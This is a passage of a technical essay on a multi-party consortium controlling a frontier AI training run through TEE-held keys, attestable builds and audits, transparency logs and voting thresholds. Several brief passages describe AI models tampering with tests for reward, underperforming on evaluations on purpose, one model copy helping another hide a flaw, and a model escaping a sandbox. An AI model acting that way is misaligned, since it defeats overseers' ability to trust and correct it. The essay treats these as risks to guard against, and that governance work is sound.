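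This gives a chip maker two powers over the vote. It could certify a false chip, which would then pass the members' check and receive the model. It could also revoke the certificate of a genuine chip. Servers already training would carry on until they next had to attest, and would then get no keys, even if all five members wanted them to. A maker might revoke a certificate for a good reason, such as learning that someone had extracted the signing keys from a batch of chips, or because its government ordered it to.

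Using chips from two makers does not help much, because either maker alone could betray the members or block a server. A false processor would receive the keys directly, and a false GPU attached to a genuine processor would receive the decrypted model from the approved software. NVIDIA makes both chips in Vera Rubin NVL72, so the members have to trust one company instead of two, but that company has more power.

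The members can take back some of this power. NVIDIA supplies a verifier that runs locally, so they could check the reports themselves instead of relying on its online service. They could then vote on whether to honor a revocation, though overruling NVIDIA would be risky if the chips really were compromised. The members can't fully check the design of the chips, however. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, found that most elements of the system remain closed, either embedded in the GPU or distributed only as compiled programs. An auditor for the members can read some of the drivers and tools but has to take much of the rest on trust.

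NVIDIA has also begun to set its own conditions for customers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the company will require location verification from neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool is called Fleet Intelligence, and Nertney and Gilson list "fleet intelligence" among the uses to which NVIDIA is extending its attestation methods. The requirement has no start date, and it concerns smuggling, not training. Still, NVIDIA is not a neutral supplier, and a government that can direct it may have more influence over a cluster than its one vote in five suggests.

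### Leverage at 5 percent and at 90 percent

The members' power depends on how much the developer would lose by leaving, which changes over the run. On the first day there is no checkpoint, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Three months later, it would leave behind the only usable copies of an expensive model.

Let *C* be the cost of the whole run, *f* the fraction already completed, and *S* the cost of moving elsewhere. Finishing on the governed cluster costs (1 − *f*)*C*, while moving and starting over costs *C* + *S*. Leaving therefore costs the developer an extra *fC* + *S*.

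Suppose the run costs $1 billion, spread evenly over 100 days. That cost is plausible. VentureBeat cites Epoch AI research estimating that frontier training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and infers that billion-dollar runs may be near. Suppose also that the developer has no readable checkpoint, that it can rent an equally good cluster at the same price, and that moving takes 10 days and costs $20 million.

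| | At 5% of the run | At 90% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing on the governed cluster | $950 million, 95 days | $100 million, 10 days |
| Starting over elsewhere | $1,020 million, 110 days | $1,020 million, 110 days |
| Extra cost of leaving | $70 million, 15 days | $920 million, 100 days |

At 5 percent, leaving adds 7 percent to the budget and about two weeks to the schedule. A developer that strongly objected to the members' decisions might well accept that. At 90 percent, it would pay for almost a whole second run and fall more than three months behind. If each day of delay cost another $5 million in lost business, leaving would cost a total of $145 million at 5 percent and $1.42 billion at 90 percent.

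The assumptions mostly favor the members. A developer that owns its cluster can restart the same machines outside the scheme instead of moving, which reduces its loss at 5 percent to about $50 million. A developer can also reuse what it learned in the first attempt. If that cuts the compute for the second by a fifth, the loss at 90 percent falls from $920 million to $720 million. But if no equivalent cluster is available, the delay could be much longer than 10 days.

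The figures also hold only if the members can stop the run. Refusing a software update would not stop it, because the old software remains approved and can keep running. When the run is 90 percent complete, only 10 days of training remain, and servers with permanent keys could finish before anyone made them attest again. The members' leverage late in the run therefore depends heavily on short-lived keys.

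Strong leverage late in a run also has drawbacks for the scheme. Three members could demand something unrelated to safety in return for renewing the keys to a $900 million asset. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment it can't take back and the other can then exploit that. A developer that foresees it will want strict limits on what the members may refuse, or will have a strong motive to keep a secret copy. The members would also find it hard to carry out their threat, because doing so would destroy something valuable that a partner firm or a government may itself want.

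The early weakness is harder to repair with keys. The developer could train its next system from an encrypted predecessor that the members already control, so that it would lose the predecessor by leaving, even on the first day. It could also deposit a large sum that it forfeits by leaving, but then a contract restrains it and the keys add little. A run that starts from scratch needs some other legal or physical restraint on the developer for the first weeks.

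The members can also lose their leverage when training ends. They still control the finished model's key if the model runs only on attested servers, but they lose all control once the developer receives a readable copy to deploy as it likes.

### Who makes the first keys

Everything so far assumes that the developer doesn't already have the keys. The simplest way to set up an encrypted system is for the customer to create a key and upload it, as in Azure Confidential Clean Rooms. If the developer did this, it could keep a copy and ignore the vote.

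The voting service can create the keys inside its own TEEs instead. As with any new CCF service, the members would have to check the software on the initial nodes before letting the service generate a key. To guard against a faulty or rigged random number generator, each member could send the service a secret random number to mix into the key. As long as one member's number is truly random and stays secret, nobody can predict the key from the other numbers.

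The members can also create a key together without any of them seeing it, using a method that Torben Pedersen published in 1991. In the earlier example, whoever picked the line y = 7 + 4x knew the key, 7. In Pedersen's method, each member picks their own line. Suppose three members pick y = 2 + x, y = 4 + 2x and y = 1 + x. Each member tells the first member their line's value at x = 1, the second its value at x = 2, and the third its value at x = 3.

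The first member gets 3, 6 and 2, and adds them to make 11. The second adds 4, 8 and 3 to make 15, and the third adds 5, 10 and 4 to make 19. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to y = 7 + 4x, but no one drew that line or has seen the 7. Real versions include checks that expose a member who sends false values. Once the service puts the key together, the key is still only as safe as the TEE that holds it.

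If the voting service failed and its keys were lost, the developer would lose the whole model, so it will reasonably ask for a backup key. But if the developer held that key, it could bypass the vote. The backup should therefore consist of recovery shares like CCF's, with none going to the developer. The developer would then depend on enough members keeping their shares.

Even if the keys are made safely, someone could have kept a readable copy of the model. Searching can't rule this out, because a copy on a disk in a drawer leaves no trace, so the members have to ensure that no readable copy ever exists outside the TEEs. The first approved server would generate the random starting weights after the keys exist, and every server would have to attest from the first step onward. For each checkpoint, the service would record its hash, the hash of the checkpoint it came from, and the measurement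 of the software that produced it. The members could then trace the records back to the start and check for gaps.

If the scheme begins mid-run, no such unbroken record exists, and the members should assume that the developer kept the last unencrypted checkpoint. Leaving then costs only (*f* − *g*)*C* + *S*, where *g* is the fraction of the run completed when that checkpoint was saved. In the example, a developer that joined the scheme at 40 percent and left at 90 percent would lose $520 million instead of $920 million.

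The same formula applies to any readable copy that leaves the TEEs later. Engineers have ordinary reasons to want one, such as testing the model on another machine or finding out why training has slowed, and NVIDIA's profiling tool Nsight does not work in confidential mode. But if they export a checkpoint at 85 percent, the cost of leaving at 90 percent drops to $70 million, the same as at 5 percent. Tests would therefore have to run on attested servers too, and the approved software must have no hidden way to export the model. The members cannot check this from the software's hash.

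## Approving code the voters may not be allowed to read

When the members vote on a new version of secret training software, they approve a hash. The hash doesn't reveal what the code does, and it normally comes from the developer, whom the members want to constrain. Imamura traces this problem to 2004, when Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble argued that people who rely on attestation care about a program's properties, not which exact program is running.

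The developer could offer the members more than a hash. The options differ in who sees the source code (the text that engineers write) and whom the members have to trust.

| Option | Who sees the source | What the members learn | Whom or what they trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source | The members' reviewers | What the source does, as far as the reviewers understand it | The developer's build process |
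| Read the source and rebuild the program | The members' reviewers | Also that the servers run a program made from that source | The reviewers and their tools |
| Have a TEE build the program | Nobody outside the developer | That the program came from source with a certain hash | The chip maker and a public build program |
| Have a TEE build and audit it | Nobody outside the developer | Also that the source got certain results in automated checks | The chip maker, the build program and the audit tools |

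### Reading the source and rebuilding the program

The developer could let reviewers read the source code on its own premises, under a confidentiality agreement. But the servers run the output of a build, the process that turns source code and libraries into finished programs and disk images. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) describes the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which attackers broke into the company's build server and added code to its updates. The source code never changed, so nobody could have found the addition by reading it. A developer that wanted to deceive the members wouldn't have to break in, because it runs the build server.

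Reproducible builds solve this problem. Engineers remove every source of variation from the build so that the same source produces the same output, bit for bit. A reviewer can then repeat the build on a separate machine and compare the hashes. According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), the reviewer needs all the build tools, a deterministic environment and about as much computing power as the original build used.

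Builds are hard to make deterministic because they pick up timestamps, file paths and the order in which files are stored. Hugenroth and colleagues report that Debian, a large open-source operating system, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that were irreproducible fell from 6.1 percent in the 2017 release to 2.0 percent in the 2023 release. Companies that already run TEEs are still working on reproducible builds. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) describes how Meta built the Linux kernel twice and got about 4,800 identical object files. This proof of concept used the public kernel, without the additional changes in Meta's own TEE kernels, and Lilly had to switch off some features, such as signing kernel modules with a new key for each build.

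The bigger obstacle for the consortium is that a reviewer needs the source code to rebuild it. If the developer admits reviewers from only two of the five members, the other three must trust those reviewers' report of the result.

### Builds that nobody has to repeat

Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds, which use a TEE to certify a single build so that nobody needs to repeat it. A fresh TEE starts from a public disk image whose measurement anyone can compute. Inside it, a small program records the hash of the source code before the build begins. The build runs in a sandbox, a restricted area within the TEE, because build scripts can execute arbitrary commands and might otherwise tamper with the recorded hash. The hardware then signs a statement containing the image's measurement and the hashes of the source and the finished program.

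The prototype built eleven projects, including the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, in 1 hour 34 minutes inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), compared with 1 hour 22 minutes without one. A stricter sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes. Starting the TEE added about 42 seconds per build. These delays are trivial next to the length of a training run. The projects needed no changes to their source code.

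The prototype did not try to keep the source secret, but *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that can. The developer first checks the build machine's attestation, then sends the source through an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the machine's owner never sees readable code. The members learn only that the approved program came from source with a certain hash. In Arko and Asad's words, this establishes "provenance and build-process integrity, not software intent."

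That still has some value, because it commits the developer to one version of the source. If a court or an auditor later obtains the code, they can check whether the servers ran it. The commitment fails if the developer deletes the source, so the members should require an encrypted copy in storage that the developer doesn't control.

Attestable builds also depend on trusting the chip maker. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build in TEEs from several makers and comparing the results. A false result from one maker's TEE would then differ from the others, so the members need only one honest maker and don't have to know which one it is. However, using several TEEs makes the source harder to keep secret, because a flaw in any of them could expose it.

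### Attestable Audit step by step

Imamura's *Attestable Audit* adds an automated inspection to the attestable build. It runs two programs, a builder and an auditor, in TEEs. Their code must be public so that the members can compute each program's measurement. The developer's code stays secret, and the protocol assumes that the developer may present forged, outdated or mismatched certificates.

1. The developer feeds its source code to the builder, which returns the finished program and a build certificate. The certificate contains the hash of the source, the hash of the build settings and the measurement of the program. The developer then feeds the same source and settings to the auditor. The audit certificate contains the same two hashes, the audit's settings and its verdicts.
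2. The developer installs the program on its servers.
3. The developer sends both certificates to the members' verifier.
4. A server attests in the usual way and thereby proves the measurement of the program it is running.
5. The verifier computes the builder's measurement from its public release and checks that a genuine TEE running that builder signed the build certificate.
6. It does the same for the auditor and the audit certificate.
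7. It checks that both certificates contain the same source hash and the same hash of the build settings, and that the measurement in the build certificate equals the one the server has just proved.

Suppose the build certificate links source a1f3 to program 77c2 (hashes shortened to four characters), and the audit certificate records no findings for source a1f3. If a server attests that it is running 77c2, the members know that its program came from source that passed the audit. If a developer had harmless code audited but installed a different program, the server's hash wouldn't match the one in the build certificate.

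The strength of a verdict depends on the type of audit. A formal proof can establish that code meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that nothing failed during that test. Imamura also allows for audits by an AI model, which would need a TEE that includes a GPU.

The prototype takes a single Python script, checks its syntax and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes in Python code. These checks run inside an Intel SGX enclave, which then signs the result together with the script's hash. The prototype therefore demonstrates the audit certificate, but not the builder or the complete chain of checks. A training system consists of many programs running on thousands of machines, and no scanner of this type can determine whether a training method will produce a dangerous model.

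Imamura also warns that the developer "may run many audits and disclose only favourable ones," which is a serious weakness when the developer is under constraint. A certificate shows the result of one audit, but other audits may have failed. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the certificates should prescribe the audits. The consortium could vote on a fixed list of audits and refuse any version that lacks a certificate for each of them.

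A prescribed list would not stop the developer from running the checks in private and adjusting the code until it passed, because the auditor and its settings are public. This is harmless if the engineers pass by fixing real faults, but they could also learn which wording gets a bad function past an AI reviewer. The members could make these rehearsals less useful by supplying some test inputs only after the developer has committed to a source hash.

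Certificates can also become invalid during a run. If researchers find a serious flaw in the TEE that issued a build certificate, the chip maker revokes that version, and the developer has to build the program again. The new build may have a different measurement, in which case the developer has to reinstall its software across the cluster. A reproducible build avoids this because its measurement stays the same and only the certificate changes. The audit machine's location also matters, because its owner might be able to forge certificates through physical access.

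### The same program with a different reward

Even a perfect review of the code leaves out much of what determines a model's behavior. A training program reads its data from storage. It also reads hyperparameters, which are settings such as how strongly each step changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the program gives the model a task, scores the attempt and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. The scoring rule may be in a separate file.

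Suppose the members have read and approved a program that trains a model to write software. It gives 1 point if the model's code passes a set of tests and subtracts a penalty, λ, if a monitor detects that the model tampered with the tests. The program reads λ from a settings file.

| Outcome | λ = 2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
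| Passes by tampering and is noticed | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With λ at 2, tampering scores worse than an honest failure. With λ at 0, it scores as well as an honest solution, so training no longer discourages it. The program and its measurement are the same in both cases. A reviewer could easily miss the problem in the middle column, where tampering is penalized but a model that can't solve a task still gains by cheating. The penalty works only if λ is greater than 1.

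The members could therefore approve the settings file as well. Imamura also describes policies that restrict a TEE to certain containers (packages of software and its libraries). A control of this kind is essential because much AI software consists of Python scripts. If the approved image contains a Python interpreter that will run any script, the approval covers almost nothing. A library loaded at run time can also change without affecting the application's own measurement.

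Each additional hashed file requires another vote whenever it changes, and engineers may adjust hyperparameters several times during a run. For some settings, a rule would work better than a hash. For example, the approved program could refuse to start unless λ is at least 2, which would leave the developer free to choose any higher value without another vote.

But the developer could keep λ at 2 and choose tasks on which the monitor rarely notices tampering. Approving a hash of the dataset would prevent later substitutions, but it wouldn't tell the members what the dataset contains. Reading 10 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute would take one person about 57,000 years without breaks. In reinforcement learning, the model generates part of its own training data during the run, so no hash of that part exists when the members vote. They would have to approve the program that generates and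 filters that data, and check samples of its output.

### Testing the model as well as the code

The members can also test the trained model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running safety tests on a model inside a TEE, which is a different idea from Imamura's despite the similar name. The developer supplies the encrypted model and the auditor supplies encrypted test questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The TEE publishes the score with an attestation that identifies the model and the test. Users can later verify that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

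Their prototype tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into the TEE's memory. It used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarizing and toxic output. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. Most of this difference came from running the model on a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that TEEs with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about a factor of five.

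The consortium could require such a test before renewing the key to a checkpoint. In the example, the test might reveal that a model had learned to tamper with tests, whether the cause was λ, the data or the code. But the questions have to provoke the behavior, and Schnabl and colleagues mention models that intentionally underperform during evaluations. Because the test comes after the training it examines, it can keep the members from letting a bad run continue, but it can't replace their approval of software that might leak the model.

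### Microsoft's log without a vote

Microsoft considered having users approve code updates in advance for one of its AI services, but rejected the idea. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (Russinovich 2024) describes the service, which runs finished models inside TEEs so that not even Microsoft can read customers' questions. Some security fixes are urgent, and Microsoft considers it impractical to wait for all users to review and approve each one, so it allows updates at any time, provided that it first enters them in a public log.

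Withholding keys enforces this rule, much as it would enforce a vote. A server needs a private key to decrypt customers' questions, and the key service releases it only if the server shows receipts proving that its disk image and container policy are in the log. Administrators may change the conditions for releasing keys, but those changes go into the log too. Because all users get the same logged software, Microsoft can't secretly give one customer a malicious version. In 2026 Russinovich still listed the service as a preview, for the speech recognition model Whisper.

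Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such a log in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023). Cloud services often change weekly, so full reviews would delay security fixes. They also think reviewers can't realistically catch everything, since people still find critical flaws in software many years after its release. They argue that a permanent record deters misconduct because culprits know an auditor may eventually identify them.

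Their log runs on CCF. The service combines the hashes of all entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, which it signs. Changing any old entry would change this hash. The service can prove that one entry out of a million is in the log by supplying only about 20 intermediate hashes. A receipt can also show that a version was still the latest a day ago, which stops a host from quietly going back to older software with a known flaw.

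Such a log can require that an entry meet certain conditions. For example, it could require that particular tools have analyzed the code, that a TEE built it, that someone other than the developer holds a copy, or that it has an audit certificate of the type Imamura proposes. Signing Transparency, which Microsoft (2025) announced in preview that November, checks the signer's identity before it records a release. Someone who stole a signing key could still sign malicious software, but would have to leave a public record of it to pass users' checks.

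A veto can keep bad code from running, whereas a log only helps assign blame afterwards. Microsoft's practical objection to prior approval is weaker for a consortium, because five members with paid reviewers can respond much faster than all the users of a cloud service. The point that reviewers make mistakes applies fully, so a consortium with a veto would still want a log to find out later what it had wrongly approved.

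The choice between them should depend on whether the members can undo the damage. If an update teaches the model something they object to, they can refuse to renew the keys until the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint. With daily keys, a log would work like a veto delayed by a day, if someone checks each entry the same day. But if an update copies the readable model to a disk outside the TEEs, the members cannot retrieve the copy by voting later. So they could insist on approving in advance any code that can decrypt, store or send a checkpoint, and accept a log entry for the rest.

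This division works only if the rest of the code can't reach the checkpoints on its own. Microsoft uses a similar method for some of OpenAI's proprietary inference code. Where it can't make the source public, it may instead rely on a sandbox with limited network and disk access to show that the code doesn't leak data. A sandbox around secret training code could also help keep the model from escaping, but it would not limit what the model learns.

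### How much code the reviewers would face

Approving every change in advance would be a large and growing job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, who had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by the company's model Claude. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request also grew, from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026.

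Suppose 100 engineers work on the code that the members have to approve, and each merges 2.5 pull requests a day, about a tenth of Cherny's pace. At 72 lines per pull request, they merge 18,000 lines a day. If a careful reviewer can cover 300 lines an hour for six hours a day, reading all of it takes 10 full-time reviewers, or 50 if each of the five members wants its own review. At an eighth of that output, roughly the 2024 level, each member would have needed only one or two reviewers.

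The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The number of engineers and the reading speed are guesses, DX's median comes from its own customer data and not from a frontier laboratory, and a few very large changes could push the average far above the median. But much of a laboratory's code is never used in a training run, and AI tends to write more lines than people do for the same task. Kwa (2026), a note from the AI evaluation organization METR, cautions that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Anthropic's research staff estimate that their output is about four times what it was, according to The Next Web. Companies' claims about AI-written code also deserve some caution, since Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had probably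 not come true.

Review would also delay updates. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), an industry group's guide, advises operators to add a new version's measurement to the list of accepted values before installing it. If adding it required a vote, each day of review would delay installation by a day. With weekly updates, each member's 10 reviewers would finish one week's 90,000 lines just as the next week's arrived.

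AI reviewers could read far more code than human reviewers, and an attestable audit could let them do so without giving the members the source. But if Claude writes most of the code and the members also use Claude to review it, the reviewer may miss the same faults the author missed. If a Claude model were deliberately hiding something, another copy might help hide it. To avoid these problems, the members would need a model from a different company, and the developer might be reluctant to let a competitor's model read its training code, even inside a TEE.

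A more promising approach is to have the members read less code. They could closely review a small program that holds the keys, encrypts the checkpoints and controls the network, and let the developer's fast-changing research code run in a sandbox under it. Hugenroth and colleagues' build system has fewer than 5,000 lines, not counting the operating system and the sandbox software. One person could read a program of that size in about 17 hours, and it would seldom need to change. But the members would give up most of their control over how the developer trains the model, and would have to rely on tests of the checkpoints.

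### Two approvals that went wrong

A case from cryptocurrency shows what can happen when people approve code they have not understood. Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency comes from, lets holders of its tokens vote on changes to its software. In May 2023 they passed a proposal that its author said used the same logic as one they had approved earlier. The code was in fact different, and it soon gave the author 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones, and full control of later decisions. The attacker later proposed undoing the takeover, and that proposal passed.

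The code was public throughout, so anyone could have compared the two proposals, but too few voters did so before the vote closed. Access to a developer's source would therefore protect the consortium only if someone were assigned to read it. When a developer describes an update as "the same as last week's, with one bug fix", reviewers need to compare its source line by line with last week's. They also need evidence from a reproducible or attestable build that the new measurement came from the source they compared.

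In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from one of its wallets, in the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. Several people had to approve any transfer from that wallet, and all of them approved this one. Their screens showed a routine transfer, but what they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Requiring several signatures did not help, because the signers relied on the same software to show them what they were signing. The consortium would have the same weakness if all five members viewed proposals on a website run by the developer. Each member should use its own software on its own machine to open the proposal and check that the measurement matches the version its reviewers examined, then confirm the result with the other members over a separate channel before signing.

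## Thresholds, vetoes, deadlines and emergency changes

Members who can check what they are signing still need a rule for how many must sign. In the opening example, five outside parties had one vote each and the developer had none. A developer would probably ask for votes before joining, and the cloud company that hosts the machines might too.

### Seven votes and four parties

Suppose the consortium has seven votes: two for the developer, one for the cloud host, two for a government and two for a group of auditors. A change needs five of them, so *n* is 7 and *k* is 5.

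If members withhold *b* votes from a change, at most *n* − *b* remain. The change fails when *n* − *b* is smaller than *k*, so members must withhold at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it. Here that is 7 − 5 + 1, or 3.

The developer therefore cannot pass or block a change with its two votes alone. It needs the support of two other parties to pass a change and one to block it. The other three parties have five votes between them, enough to approve code that the developer opposes.

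The number of votes a party holds can be a misleading measure of its power. With the threshold *k* at 5, any three parties can pass a change but no two can, so the host's one vote gives it as much power as the developer's two. Raising or lowering the threshold by one would end this equality.

| Votes to pass | Votes to block | Who can pass a change | Who can block one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (CCF's default majority) | 4 | Any two of the developer, the government and the auditors | Nobody |
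| 5 | 3 | Any three parties | Nobody |
| 6 | 2 | The developer, the government and the auditors together | Any of those three |
| 7 | 1 | All four together | Anyone |

With a threshold of 4 or 6 votes, the host's vote never affects the result. Absences also affect who has a veto. If the auditors can't be reached for a weekend, only five votes are left, and each of the other three parties has a veto until Monday.

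### When the developer has to agree

Suppose the government, the auditors and the host use their five votes to approve a new version of the training software and withdraw the old one. If the developer operates the cluster, these voters can't make its engineers install the new version, but servers running the old version stop receiving keys, so the developer has to accept the new code or stop training. The danger to the developer is greater if the host operates the cluster, because the host could install the new version itself and the voting service would give it the keys to the developer's model.

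The consortium could stop the other parties from running their own code on the developer's model by requiring the developer's two votes to be among the five needed for a change. A change would then need the developer and any two of the other parties. The others could still put pressure on the developer by withdrawing the old version.

Requiring the developer's consent for every decision, however, would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The developer could block the withdrawal of dangerous code, the removal of a machine it had tampered with, or a halt, and so keep every permission it had ever received. It makes more sense to require its consent for new code and new voting rules, but not for decisions that take a permission away.

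### A threshold for each kind of change

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes AI chips that accept new rules only with *k* of *n* signatures. It suggests that a new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a setting within an agreed range. The same reasoning applies to a cluster, where a decision should need many votes if wrongly approving it would do lasting damage, and few votes if wrongly rejecting it would.

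For the seven votes, the thresholds might look like this:

| Decision | Votes needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a machine | 4 | It happens often, and the machine still has to run approved code |
| Approve new code | 5, including the developer's 2 | New code could copy the model to an unprotected disk |
| Change the voting rules | 6, including the developer's 2 | New rules could remove every other limit |
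| Remove a suspect machine | 2 | A mistake costs little, and the machine can return |
| Halt the run | 4, or any one party for a day | The checkpoint survives, so training can resume |

Changing the voting rules should require at least as many votes as the most protected decision. If five votes could change the rules, five members could lower a threshold of six and then do whatever it had prevented. Changing the voting service's code should require as many votes, since the code could be rewritten to ignore the rules. Small decisions can also add up to a large one. If two votes were enough to remove any number of machines, they would be enough to halt the run by removing all of them, so the two-vote rule needs a limit, such as 20 machines a week.

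### Whether one member should be able to halt

A member who sees the model leaking on a Sunday night can't wait for three others to respond. Unlike a leak, a mistaken halt can be reversed. But in the earlier example of a $1 billion, 100-day run, each day of delay costs $10 million in idle machines. A partner firm that competes with the developer might be glad to cause that loss, and a government might threaten it to get something else.

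A time limit would reduce the scope for abuse. One party could stop the run for 24 hours, after which training would resume unless four votes extended the halt. That party would then have to wait 30 days before trying again. In 100 days, it could delay training by at most four days on its own. This would cost $40 million, which is a large sum but only 4 percent of the budget.

ENS DAO, a cryptocurrency organization whose token holders vote on proposals, has a similar arrangement, with a council for emergencies. The council can cancel proposals, for example when voters have approved something malicious, but according to ENS DAO's *Security council*, it "cannot propose, amend, or otherwise initiate governance actions." ENS DAO suggests requiring four of the council's eight signatures, since a higher number makes coordination harder and a lower one makes the council easier to corrupt.

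An attacker who captured ENS DAO's council could cancel any proposal, including one to abolish the council. ENS DAO therefore lets anyone remove the council's power after two years. A consortium should likewise ensure that a member who calls a halt can't block the vote to end it.

### Unanimous approvers or a supermajority

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that many of these choices also arise for states that want joint rules for AI chips, which the chips themselves would enforce. In the basic arrangement, the approvers are a few major states or blocs, and all of them must sign each update to the rules. An update expires after a set period (three months, for example) unless a smaller group, such as a majority of the approvers, extends it.

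Unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed against it, but it also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide how strictly everyone treats that risk. Adding approvers makes this problem worse and slows decisions. In a training cluster, the least worried approver will often be the developer, which has the most to gain from continuing to train.

The alternative is a supermajority, perhaps with more votes for some states than for others. Aarne and Petrie warn that the other states could then join together against a state that lacks the votes to block them. Those states might slow down a type of chip that mainly this state uses, or force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie say that *n* − *k* votes are enough to block, but blocking takes one more. In the example, *n* − *k* is 2, and the developer's two votes can't block anything. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to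 insist on a veto in practice.

The paper argues that states might still accept a supermajority rule if none of them knew which state it would be used against. A frontier developer knows the rule would be used against it, because the consortium exists to constrain it, so it will probably bargain for a veto, much as a major state would.

### Approvals that expire

A vote for stricter rules achieves little if the operator can keep using the old ones. Aarne and Petrie would have each chip lock down when its current update expires. The first updates might last only a month, so that programmers could fix bugs quickly, and later ones could last longer. If updates were voluntary, a state could wait until its rivals had installed the stricter rules and then be the only one able to break them.

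Petrie and Aarne describe a license that works similarly. The chip needs a new license at regular intervals, and each license names the oldest version of the rules that the chip may still use. With a three-month license, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. The daily keys described earlier would reduce this to a day.

Petrie and Aarne also point out that when a license measures use instead of time, an operator can leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later. Keys that expire after a set number of training steps have the same weakness. A paused server could finish its remaining steps weeks after the members had withdrawn their approval, though with daily keys it would have at most a day's worth left.

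Individual votes need an expiry date as well. BlockSec (2026) estimates that thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, on April 1, 2026. Any action required approval from two of the five members of Drift's security council. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that the thieves tricked two members into signing a transfer of control in advance. Such signatures normally expire after about 90 seconds, but the thieves used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. Four Pillars found that Drift had also set the waiting period between approval and execution to zero, so the transfer took effect as soon as the second approval arrived.

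A consortium could avoid both mistakes by letting unused ballots expire after a few days and making approved code wait several hours before it can receive keys. CCF carries out an accepted proposal immediately, so the members would have to add the waiting period to their constitution.

### Hold-ups and secret signatures

Expiry dates give more power to anyone who refuses to sign. If every approver has to agree to a renewal, any one of them can let the current rules run out and demand concessions from the others. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if that approver has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because refusing to renew could then disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

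A recent comparison comes from the UN Security Council, which has to renew the mandates of many of its missions. Any of its five permanent members can veto a renewal. Gaston reports in *Beyond the Veto* that a veto ended the mission in Western Sahara after 35 years.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the current rules than to approve new ones. If three of the seven votes could extend the current code, the developer and the host could keep it running indefinitely. With a threshold of four, the developer would need support from the government or the auditors, and blocking an extension would also take four votes. The table above therefore sets the threshold for a longer halt at four. A higher threshold would be pointless, since four votes could stop the run anyway by refusing the next extension.

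Easy extensions create a risk of double signing. An approver could publicly sign a stricter update and secretly sign an extension of the old version for its own data centers. The chips there would have no way of knowing that the update existed. Aarne and Petrie discuss several remedies, all with drawbacks:

- Extensions could require more signatures, but this brings back the hold-up problem. If two of three approvers have to sign, any two can refuse and make demands of the third.
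- Chips could prove remotely which version they are running and refuse to go back to an older one. But an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret data center.
- The approvers' signing keys could be kept in devices that number every signature and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. How to build such a system is still a research question.

A training cluster with one voting service largely avoids double signing, because every server gets its keys from the same service and the ledger records every extension. Double signing would become a problem again if the chips checked signatures without contacting the service.

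Aarne and Petrie also consider deliberately keeping the hold-up power. AI development would then need the consent of every major party, which some would consider appropriate for a technology that could endanger everyone. They think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research and development, so that a dispute wouldn't shut down AI systems people already relied on.

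### Fallback rules and rules that only loosen

When an update expires, a chip could switch to simpler, stricter rules instead of locking down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls these rules "baseline rulesets". Aarne and Petrie compare them to a bill of rights, because they would always permit some computing, such as work on small models. In a training cluster, the fallback might let the servers run finished models for customers but not train new ones. A deadlock would then delay the developer's next model without cutting off its income.

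A fallback would make a supermajority easier to accept, because the outvoted party would keep something. Aarne and Petrie doubt that it would satisfy a major state that had to give up frontier research indefinitely, and it probably wouldn't satisfy a frontier developer either. They add that a fallback that allows too much would make the rules ineffective, while one that allows too little would be useless. If nobody can revoke the fallback, fixing a security flaw in it would require the users' cooperation.

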